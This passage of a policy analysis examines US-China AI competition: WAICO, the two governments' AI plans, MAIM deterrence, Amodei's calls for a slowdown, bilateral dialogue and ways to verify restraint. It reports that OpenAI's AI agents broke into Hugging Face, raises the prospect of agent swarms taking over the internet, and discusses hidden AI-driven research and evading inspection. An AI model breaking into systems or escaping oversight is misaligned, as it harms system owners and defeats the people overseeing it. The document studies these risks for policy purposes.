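Standards could turn this help into a lasting advantage. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards and making systems work together among WAICO's main functions. Suppose members agreed on a specification for data centres that Huawei's equipment already met. A government that followed it would find it easiest to buy from Huawei, and its engineers would learn Huawei's software. Switching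 later to an American supplier would mean retraining them and rewriting programs. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo describe almost the same process when they accuse the United States of building hegemony through dependence.

Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, also sees WAICO as reflecting an ambition to lead global AI standards and infrastructure. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's diplomacy would win little support without impressive Chinese models, and notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the Shanghai conference. On this view, good models attract countries to WAICO, which then helps spread the models. The timing of the release could help Beijing even if Beijing didn't plan it.

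China's open models make its AI exports less comparable to America's. A country that has downloaded a model can keep running it after a quarrel with Beijing, whereas a foreign company could cut off a service it controls. The country would still need chips and maintenance, which China could supply on stricter terms.

Developing countries also have their own reasons for joining. Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, complains that they are badly under-represented in AI governance. Guterres similarly told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China can gain influence by meeting a real need without necessarily seeking to dominate anyone.

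Fear of exclusion and a desire to lead are hard to tell apart because either would lead China to seek the same partners, countries that use its technology and support its rules. The plan and WAICO are therefore very weak evidence of how afraid Chinese leaders are. WAICO's design still points somewhat towards influence, since it serves markets where China is strong and does nothing about chips, where China is vulnerable. Fear of losing those markets may well be part of the motive, but fear of American superintelligence explains almost none of it.

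### How far the two plans agree

The two plans differ much more in tone than in the policies they recommend.

| Subject | Chinese plan | American plan |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Build open-source communities and share documentation | Encourage open-source and open-weight models |
| Government use | Public services should lead in adopting AI | Federal agencies should adopt AI faster |
| Infrastructure | Build data centres, networks and clean power faster | Speed up permits for data centres and expand the grid |
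| Safety | Test systems, study how they work, prepare for emergencies | Test systems, study how they work, prepare for incidents |
| Other countries | Help developing countries obtain and use AI | Export complete AI packages to allies and partners |
| International bodies | Make the UN the main channel | Counter Chinese influence |

In practice the two governments agree on the first four subjects. Both want people to adopt AI quickly, and both treat safety as a matter for testing and research that need not slow development. On the fifth, each hopes other countries will use its technology. They openly disagree about the last, because the UN gives a voice to China's many partners among developing countries, while Washington has more power in smaller groups of its allies.

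This agreement makes the plans' language a poor guide to intentions. Trump's advisers wrote of dominance and China's drafters wrote of solidarity, but both described ways to build and spread AI. They also wrote for different readers. The American plan instructs federal agencies and includes military AI and export controls. The Chinese plan is an appeal to the world, and Beijing deals with its military and export controls in other documents. China's closer counterpart to the American plan is the domestic AI+ Action Plan of August 2025, so comparing only the two July documents makes China look more cooperative than it is.

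### Whether anything in it limits a dominance bid

The plan does not legally bind China, and it contains no deadlines, inspections or penalties. It does not mention military AI or set limits on computing power or model capabilities. It also does not address AI systems that carry out AI research, the route to monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most.

A few of the plan's provisions could become the start of a limit on bids for AI dominance. Under its risk-based approach, governments could put automated AI research in the most dangerous category. The plan also proposes platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments, which might one day let Chinese and American inspectors accept each other's findings. But to restrain a bid for dominance, governments would have to agree on a threshold, give inspectors access and decide what happens when someone crosses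 the threshold, and the plan does none of this.

Open-source release might restrain China a little, since a country that publishes its best models gives away part of its lead. But the plan only encourages open release, and the exception for sensitive technology would cover any model valuable enough to affect that lead. Open release by China would not restrain an American company, which could study China's open models and keep its own secret.

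WAICO's treaty seems no stricter. Xinhua assured governments that joining would not place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development, a promise that is attractive to countries that want to grow but discouraging to anyone hoping for arms control. The ethics plan from the 2026 conference calls on countries to find governance approaches that suit them, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*, so each government decides its own limits.

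In the plan, China asked for faster AI development everywhere and did not ask for limits. This counts against Dodge and Hochberg's view that Beijing supports international restrictions in order to slow America down. It is also weak evidence that Chinese leaders did not see an American bid for dominance as an urgent danger in July 2025, because a government that did would have had reason to propose limits on both countries. But they may have expected Washington to refuse, or been unwilling to accept limits themselves. The United States has not joined WAICO, so if WAICO's members adopted a strict rule, it would restrain China but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

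## What the readings imply for an agreement on mutual restraint

A mutual-restraint regime is any arrangement, by treaty or by threat, under which the United States and China both refrain from trying for a decisive lead in AI. MAIM is the version that relies mainly on threats. China's governance plan is not such a regime, because it would leave both countries free to try. Whether China would accept a mutual-restraint regime, cheat on it or sabotage American projects depends partly on which of the three positions best describes its leaders.

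### What each position predicts

If Chinese leaders believe that the United States is seeking dominance through AI, they should want a halt on both sides, because China is behind and a halt would make it safer. But they would refuse limits that froze the American lead, and they would insist on inspecting American data centres. They might also keep a secret project going as insurance, since a state that could not survive being cheated cannot safely trust its rival much. If they saw AI systems taking over AI research in America, they would have a strong motive for sabotage, and the threat of it might deter Washington, as MAIM is meant to do. Leaders this suspicious would also be the most likely to mistake an ordinary data centre for part of a bid for dominance and attack it.

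China's response also depends on the kind of American dominance its analysts fear. Cai Cuihong mainly accuses Washington of making other countries dependent on American technology. A government worried about that would promote its own exports, as China does. It would have little reason to attack a data centre, because doing so would not win back customers.

Leaders who agreed with Li Yan that no country can monopolise AI would expect less from an agreement. They would probably accept measures that required little sacrifice, such as an emergency channel, but not limits that slowed Chinese industry. They would also see no need to threaten sabotage, so MAIM would not restrain Washington. An American threat to sabotage Chinese projects might persuade them that the United States wanted dominance after all.

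If Dodge and Hochberg are right that ambition drives Chinese policy, China would support limits while it was behind and break them in secret. It might also threaten sabotage just to slow American companies down. Washington would then need intrusive inspection and credible threats of its own, so MAIM would suit Washington better than a treaty based on trust. The hardest case is Qi Haotian's, in which both countries are ambitious as well as afraid, because a threat that curbed China's ambition would also add to its fear.

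### Whether rivals could see a bid in time

Threats of sabotage work only if each side knows when to carry them out. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either side would know. He argues that MAIM relies too heavily on watching chips, computing power and data centres. A country could also pull ahead through better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data, none of which shows up in satellite images. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had built it with much less money and infrastructure than American developers used.

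Arnold also thinks that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that there are too many places to watch, since at least a dozen American labs are developing frontier models. Spying can itself raise tension, because an agent who learns how far a rival has got may also steal the rival's methods. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China, since security at American companies is lax and Chinese firms are harder to infiltrate, although the Chinese firms' open models reveal some of what they can do.

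Poor information can lead a government to raise a false alarm or to miss a real advance. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that China is close to superintelligence. In the opposite case, they miss a new model design and respond too late. Each government knows that the other may attack because of a false alarm, which gives both a reason to strike first.

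False alarms could outnumber real ones even if intelligence were good. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 large AI projects are attempts at a breakout, and analysts correctly identify nine of them but also wrongly suspect one in ten of the other 990. They would raise 108 alarms, 99 of them false. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever ordinary projects greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

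Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that red lines need not be exact. American generals have indicated, without giving a precise threshold, that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. If talks fail to make a line clear, a state can use a small act of sabotage to clarify it before attempting a larger one.

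They are right that the danger would exist anyway, but this does not show that MAIM reduces it, and one of their arguments could make it worse. They write that if a state protects its AI projects against sabotage and refuses to be open about them, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its "belligerent intentions". Dean Acheson reasoned the same way about countries that complained of NATO. But a frightened state would protect its data centres too, especially after a rival had threatened to attack them.

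### How likely MAIM is to restrain Washington

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a different objection, that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project because it would lose about as much by giving the project up as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that it might choose safer methods if its rivals threatened only the riskiest ones.

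Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the case for MAIM into three premises and estimates the probability of each. In the paper, the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur, but Delaney notes that the same logic would apply if the roles were reversed.

| Premise | Estimate | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only America has superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does AI research | Even superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon |
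| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China would not trust America to respect its sovereignty | China would fear escalation, or expect to catch up |
| If so, America backs down | 60% | Americans would rather avoid nuclear war than win dominance | Washington might think China was bluffing |

Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would slow American AI by six months or more, in the judgement of one researcher who finds the logic fairly strong.

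Delaney's result also depends heavily on what China's leaders believe. If they were certain that American superintelligence would leave them powerless, the first figure would rise to 100 per cent but the result only to 36 per cent, so the deterrent would still be unreliable. If Li Yan's view prevailed in Beijing and the first figure fell to 20 per cent, the result would be about 7 per cent, which could remove most of the deterrent. The calculation is rough, because more frightened leaders would probably also escalate sabotage further.

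Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action. But its attack on Vietnam in 1979 shows that ignoring them can be a mistake.

China's fear of American AI could also make an agreement easier to reach. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would be willing to limit its own in exchange for an American slowdown. Washington could accept that trade more easily than a demand to stop while China continued. Whether the bargain lasted would depend on how well each side could check that the other was complying.

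There is no known Chinese response to MAIM, though one may well exist in Chinese. This is a serious gap, because the scheme depends on Beijing understanding it. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones to AI's strategic importance. Delaney is less sure, because influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and so might be taken by surprise.

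### How much risk China could accept

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why inspection matters so much. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to China and racing is worth -20, because a race is expensive and dangerous. If China holds back while the United States races ahead, the result for China is -100.

Let *p* be the chance that America breaks out of the agreement. Restraint is then worth 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*, or 10 − 110*p*, to China. China does better to accept than to race if this is more than −20, which requires *p* to be below 30/110, or about 27 per cent.

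Now suppose inspectors would catch three in four breakouts early enough for China to resume racing and lose only 20. The average result of a breakout becomes ¾ × (-20) + ¼ × (-100), or -40. Restraint is then worth 10 − 50*p*, and China can accept it as long as *p* is below 60 per cent. China's leaders could sign even if they thought America was more likely than not to cheat.

Other numbers fit other beliefs about China's leaders.

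| Case | Racing | Average result of an American breakout | China accepts if the chance of a breakout is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | -20 | -100 | 27% |
| Inspectors catch one breakout in four | -20 | -80 | 33% |
| Inspectors catch three in four | -20 | -40 | 60% |
| Leaders doubt that a lead can be decisive | -5 | -30 | 38% |
| Leaders expect to gain from racing | 20 | -100 | Never |

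Poor inspection hardly helps, so Arnold's doubts about observation apply to a treaty as well as to MAIM. Leaders who doubt that a lead can be decisive have less to fear from being cheated, but also less to fear from a race, so they are not much more willing to sign than leaders who fear a decisive lead and have no inspectors. Leaders who expect to gain from racing would refuse even if they trusted America completely. The threat of American sabotage could change their minds. If sabotage would turn their gain of 20 into a loss of 20, they would be back in the first row.

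The example leaves out false alarms, which might lead China to abandon an agreement that America was keeping. It also treats the United States as one actor, although a private company could attempt a breakout without the government's approval.

Some Chinese scholars are already working on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore how the two countries could check each other's AI safety commitments, and the limits of doing so. Lu Chuanying, the Shanghai scholar who compared the two countries' paths to AGI, is a co-author. The paper is evidence that Chinese experts take verification seriously, but weaker evidence that Beijing would admit inspectors.

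### Amodei's proposals and Beijing's reply

The Chinese reaction to an American call for a slowdown is a small test of these predictions. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

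Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not want companies to stop training models. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

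Amodei was much less conciliatory about China. He warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026), but he also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. He wanted Washington to block sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

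The slowdown and the chip controls were parts of one argument. Amodei wrote that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). If American companies slowed by more than that, he argued, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Those projects would run the safety risks that American companies were avoiding, and might become able to "militarily dominate democracies". On this reasoning, a larger lead allows a longer slowdown, and chip controls help keep the lead large. To a reader in Beijing, this argument meant holding China back so that Americans had time to be careful.

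Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September. In Xinhua's English version, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI and served no one's interest. He called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development. China Central Television reported that he had been asked about American companies' claims that Chinese AI threatened the United States, and the Chinese phrase translated as "fear-mongering" literally means "spreading various threat narratives". English readers could easily mistake his reply for a dismissal of warnings about AI itself. In these reported remarks he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

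*Global Times* was blunter, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" in an editorial. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (2026) reported *Global Times*' view that the real agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development". An expert quoted in another *Global Times* article, on the *People's Daily* website, called Amodei's claims "hostile" and "groundless" (People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026)). The newspaper has less authority than the ministry, but it was responding to something Amodei had actually asked for.

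None of this shows that Beijing opposes safety measures. The head of the Ministry of State Security, who far outranks a spokesman, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to ABC News. Shultz objects that Amodei gave no evidence that people in China were unconcerned about losing control of AI.

Dodge and Hochberg would expect China to welcome a slowdown because it is behind. Guo did not welcome this one, which counts slightly against their view. But China would object to a slowdown that came with chip controls whether it wanted only safety or wanted to overtake America, so the episode is a weak test of motive. It is better evidence of what kind of offer Beijing will dislike. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, speaking to ABC News, asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting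 its access to computing power.

Amodei could not commit his own government either. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported a slowdown, but President Trump played down the idea and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chinese officials had little reason to expect the United States to promise restraint.

In November, Amodei (2026) still argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should work with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for setting up an incident-reporting hotline with China. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first.

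The sequel was mainly about American law. It proposed rules on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, the pace of frontier AI, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The speed limits would cover the activity that Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter. Congress could impose them without an agreement with China, and they would give China some protection from an American breakout. Chinese leaders would still need some way of knowing that the companies obeyed.

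### Whether restraint would give up a lead

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argued in October that Washington should avoid provoking a race because a race would carry three risks. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war, because neither side could measure the other's strength and both would have less time to think in a crisis. And companies in a hurry might neglect safety and lose control of AI, in which case neither country would win.

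Some analysts think China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and that the idea of a race comes mostly from the United States. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. But China might feel compelled to race if Americans kept insisting a race was under way. This is the spiral model, with American talk of winning as one cause of the spiral.

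Their evidence about China is weaker than their account of the dangers. They say only that China does not behave in public as if it were racing, and a government could race in secret. One of their sources on Chinese intentions is ChinaTalk's debate of April 2025, and Chinese developers have since become more open about automating AI research. China has also drafted export controls on AI technology, although they are much looser than nuclear secrecy.

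They also doubt that a country would attack a rival over its AI project. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity". On this view, MAIM would often fail to deter. But they add that a government might take the risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

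The main objection to American restraint is that it would give up an advantage that might be needed for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead gives America "room to maneuver", because it can use part of that lead to make AI safe and then negotiate from strength. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules, and that their main task is to avoid "squandering our advantage" in computing power.

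Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China does not attack first and then accepts American terms, or if the United States can overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. The plan also requires the United States to use its lead to work on safety, in which they say the Trump administration has shown little interest. And an American monopoly on superintelligence might help a dictator in the United States.

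Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, takes a position between the two. He argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of "throttling" to get one that binds both countries. In the worked example, a threat that lowered the value of racing from -20 to -40 would raise the risk China could accept from 27 to 45 per cent. But the same threat might convince Chinese leaders that America wanted to dominate. If their estimate of the chance of a breakout rose from 20 to 50 per cent, they would refuse a deal they would have accepted before the threat.

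The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rendall and colleagues want America to do more safety research, share the results and avoid talk of a race, but they do not ask it to stop while China continues. Amodei wants a slowdown, but only for as long as America's lead allows. He hopes to gain a year or two, and the lead may be too short for that. Hendrycks and Khoja cite Delaney and another critic, Peter Wildeford, as saying that the two countries are probably only months apart. To gain a year or two within Amodei's limit, America would have to widen its lead or persuade China to slow down as well. Chip controls might widen the lead, but they make China harder to persuade.

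## How the United States could show that its buildup is not a bid for dominance

American officials can do little to reassure Beijing by denying that they seek dominance through AI, because a government that did seek it would also deny it. Andrew Kydd, the political scientist whose work on suspicion Glaser used, argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a gesture reassures a rival only if it requires a sacrifice that a state with bad intentions would hesitate to make but a well-meaning state could accept.

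A gesture can reassure China only if it would do more harm to a government with something to hide than to one without. If Washington burned a billion dollars in public, China would learn nothing, because any American government could spare the money. China would learn more if Washington let Chinese inspectors into its largest data centres. A government running a secret project there would lose the project, while a government without one would lose only some privacy and trade secrets.

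Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors in. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev promised to cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, which a government planning to invade Western Europe would have kept there. Even so, Brent Scowcroft, the incoming American national security adviser, said a month later that the Cold War was not over. The Soviet economy was failing, so even an aggressive leader might have wanted a pause in the rivalry.

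Glaser's *Realists as Optimists* (1994) describes three ways a state can show that it is not greedy: it can join arms control agreements, choose defensive weapons over offensive ones, or build less than it could. Choosing defensive weapons is mostly impossible with AI because the same chips serve every purpose. That leaves agreements and restraint, which both make an insecure state somewhat less safe. Rosato, however, has long argued that such gestures reveal little because a state's intentions can change later.

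### A worked example

The likelihood-ratio method used earlier for Chinese statements works equally well for American actions. As an invented example, suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Washington is seeking dominance.

| What Washington does | Chance if it seeks dominance | Chance if it does not | Suspicion moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies seeking dominance | 95% | 95% | 50% |
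| Sets up a channel for reporting incidents | 80% | 90% | 47% |
| Opens its data centres to inspection | 10% | 60% | 14% |
| Opens them, but could hide a site elsewhere | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| Refuses inspection | 90% | 40% | 69% |

The denial does not change China's suspicion, since either kind of government would issue it. A government that does not seek dominance is six times as likely to allow inspection, so allowing it cuts the probability that the United States seeks dominance to 10/(10 + 60), or about 14 per cent. If only dominance-seekers break agreements, the risk of a broken agreement is no higher than that, well below the 27 per cent that China could accept without inspectors in the earlier payoff example.

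An analyst who was 80 per cent sure that the United States sought dominance would still be 40 per cent sure after the inspection. Inspection would reassure China less if inspectors could miss hidden sites, because a government seeking dominance would then be more willing to let them in. Refusing a Chinese request for inspection would raise suspicion, even though four in ten harmless governments would also refuse. A request that Washington is bound to reject could therefore leave both countries worse off.

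### The AI dialogue

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a new intergovernmental dialogue, as Xiao and colleagues record. On 24 July, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was ready to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI.

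Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the proposal left out chip export controls. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Economic officials are used to bargaining with each other, but they do not run the armed forces or laboratories that a serious agreement would have to cover.

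During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold another round of their AI dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 28 September, the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to Washington, but also stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua.

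Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), says Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention this pledge. The Chinese government may understand the agreement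 more loosely than Bessent does, or Xinhua may have left the pledge out of a short summary. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The November round of the dialogue may have been part of the summit, since there seems to be no public report of a separate meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

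Washington has given up very little in the measures announced so far. A government seeking dominance would also want to avoid an accidental war, so it would have good reason to agree to all of them. The American step that required the largest sacrifice that month was the rule on remote access to chips, announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If the rule affected Chinese suspicion at all, it increased it. In the interview about the military pledge, Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

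### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) noted in *What's In A Name?* that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. Trump had earlier complained on social media about the word AI, which he disliked. The order is therefore poor evidence of a project to build superintelligence, but it makes such a project harder to recognise.

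The two governments already describe their dialogue differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as calling it a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council as calling it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

China's Foreign Ministry said on 26 September that it respected the American wording. It was referring to the summit documents, because Trump had not yet signed the order. In its Chinese-language statement, the ministry added that the technology was still developing and that all sides could discuss the matter further and "seek consensus", which suggests they had not reached one. Chinese officials do not seem to have commented publicly on the order itself.

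The statement translates the American term as *chaoji zhineng*, which is also the Chinese title of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more intelligent than people. English writers can use capital letters to show that they mean Trump's term, but Chinese has none.

This could cause both false alarms and missed warnings. An agency that buys software to sort its mail may now announce a Super Intelligence programme, and a Chinese analyst who searches American documents for the term will find hundreds of harmless projects. If Washington did start a project to build superintelligence, its documents could use the same name and attract no special notice. Diplomats can tell which meaning is intended. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi discussed "artificial intelligence" and Trump "super intelligence" without any sign of confusion. Junior analysts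 and translation software are more likely to be confused, as when a Chinese website mistook Trump's "AI Force" for a military unit.

The name "Super Intelligence" would also cause trouble in an agreement, because a promise not to build it would now, read literally, forbid chatbots. Trump told reporters in Shenzhen that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington could avoid the problem by naming the activity it was willing to limit, such as AI research carried out by AI systems without human involvement.

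### What each step would show

Washington could take several steps to reassure Beijing. The table compares them, roughly from least to most persuasive.

| Step | What China would learn | Cost to the United States | How Washington could cheat | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the language of dominance | Almost nothing | A popular slogan | Change the words and keep the aim | Trump and his advisers |
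| Extend the nuclear statement | Little about American aims | Some freedom to automate | Give people a nominal role | The Pentagon |
| Report incidents | What failed, and something of what it could do | Embarrassment and some secrets | Leave out the worst cases | AI companies and spy agencies |
| Give notice of large training runs | Who is training large models, and when | Commercial secrets | Split up a run or leave it out | AI companies |
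| Narrow chip controls to military uses | Whether Washington accepts a strong Chinese AI industry | Part of its lead | Restore the controls later | Anthropic and hawks in Congress |
| Open data centres to inspection | What the largest sites are doing | Secrets and some security | Hide a site | AI companies, spy agencies and Congress |

Chinese scholars have mostly proposed the easier steps. Xiao Qian complains that the language of "winning the AI race" dominates American policy debates, and wants the two countries to discuss safety testing and communicate better about major incidents. Her main worry is that a government could mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack. Changing the language would do little to persuade Chinese analysts, who mostly dismissed the milder wording of the 2025 security strategy. It might have more effect in Washington, where officials who hear less about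 a race may feel less need to hurry.

A channel for reporting incidents would be more useful. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's servers, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a prompt warning could stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack by the US government. But a government that wanted dominance would send the same warning. An honest incident report could still accidentally reveal something about motives, for example by showing that hundreds of AI agents had been doing AI research.

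In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao suggests that the United States and China persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle in the 2024 nuclear statement, take it to the United Nations and extend it to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He also wants experts to divide nuclear operations into steps and identify the risks of AI at each one. Examining each step matters because a person could keep the final decision while AI interpreted the radar signals and recommended a launch.

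The Shenzhen pledge, as Bessent described it, already extends the principle well beyond nuclear weapons. But inspectors could hardly check compliance, because they would have to examine secret command software and could not know how people would use that software in a war. An officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes would still count as "involved". Both armed forces have a reason to interpret the pledge loosely, because both want AI to speed up their decisions.

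Cai Cuihong told Guancha.cn that the most urgent task was to stop AI from causing military miscalculation. She proposed affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons, reporting serious model failures, developing common ways to test models, and discussing a promise not to use AI to attack hospitals, power grids or nuclear facilities. She thinks cooperation is most practical where neither side has to open its most sensitive technology, and doubts that advanced chips or core model capabilities will be major topics soon.

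Cai is probably right about what the governments will accept. But her test for practical cooperation is nearly the opposite of Kydd's test for reassurance, because a state seeking dominance would refuse to open its sensitive technology. The steps that are easiest to agree on can prevent accidents, but they will do little to change Beijing's view of American aims.

The United States could notify China of large AI training runs. Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to tell the US government about runs above 10²⁶ operations, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Washington could revive the rule and share some of the information with Beijing. Countries already do something similar with missiles. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to announce ballistic missile launches in advance, and China signed a similar agreement with Russia in 2009. But a false notice about a training run inside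 a private data centre would be harder to catch than one about a missile launch, which is easy to detect. Without inspections, China would have to trust what the United States reported.

Inspectors would need to do more than tour the building. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a three-part method. AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights they were working on. Developers would keep records that let inspectors check whether those weights came from a declared training run. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could collect enough chips for a secret site.

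Shavit designed this to check compliance with rules on training, but AI research by AI systems involves much more than training. Thousands of copies of a finished model could be writing code and planning experiments on chips that the company says are answering customers. Inspectors would have to sample what the chips were doing, which would expose customers' data and the company's research. American security officials would also object that a Chinese inspector could be a spy, or could learn where to sabotage the site. Neutral inspectors, or American ones using equipment that both countries had checked, would reduce that risk.

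Narrowing the chip controls would require no inspectors, and China could see the result at once. A government trying to keep China permanently behind would be very reluctant to sell it the best chips. But a government that only wanted to increase Nvidia's sales would sell them too, and Chinese buyers know that Washington can reverse itself. Narrowing the controls by law would be more convincing than granting licences, because a president could not quickly cancel a law.

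Nobody knows how to limit chip export controls to military uses, since the PLA could rent a civilian company's computing power or use its models. Washington could offer to sell chips for data centres that accept monitoring, which would make it easier to tell civilian from military use. China might refuse, because it has already accused Nvidia of building backdoors into its chips.

The United States could show more about its aims by limiting automated AI research than by taking any of the easier steps, because a country seeking dominance would be giving up its most likely route to a decisive lead. Amodei's proposed speed limits would help show this if China could verify them. But Trump opposed global rules on AI at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), so he is unlikely to propose such limits soon.

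### What China would have to show in return

Bessent wants a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", and Xi asks for one based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Reciprocity would be hard to arrange, because the same step would burden the two countries unequally and reveal different things.

China could refuse mutual inspection of data centres because it would expose Chinese weakness. Inspectors would see American strength in US data centres, but in Chinese ones they might find a shortage of advanced chips, some smuggled Nvidia hardware and evidence of how far Huawei's replacements have progressed. All of this would help Washington tighten its chip controls. The Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan for mutual aerial photography in 1955, calling it a spying scheme, and Soviet secrecy later helped Americans imagine a missile gap that did not exist. For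 China to accept inspection, Washington would have to promise not to use the findings to enforce chip controls, and Congress would probably object.

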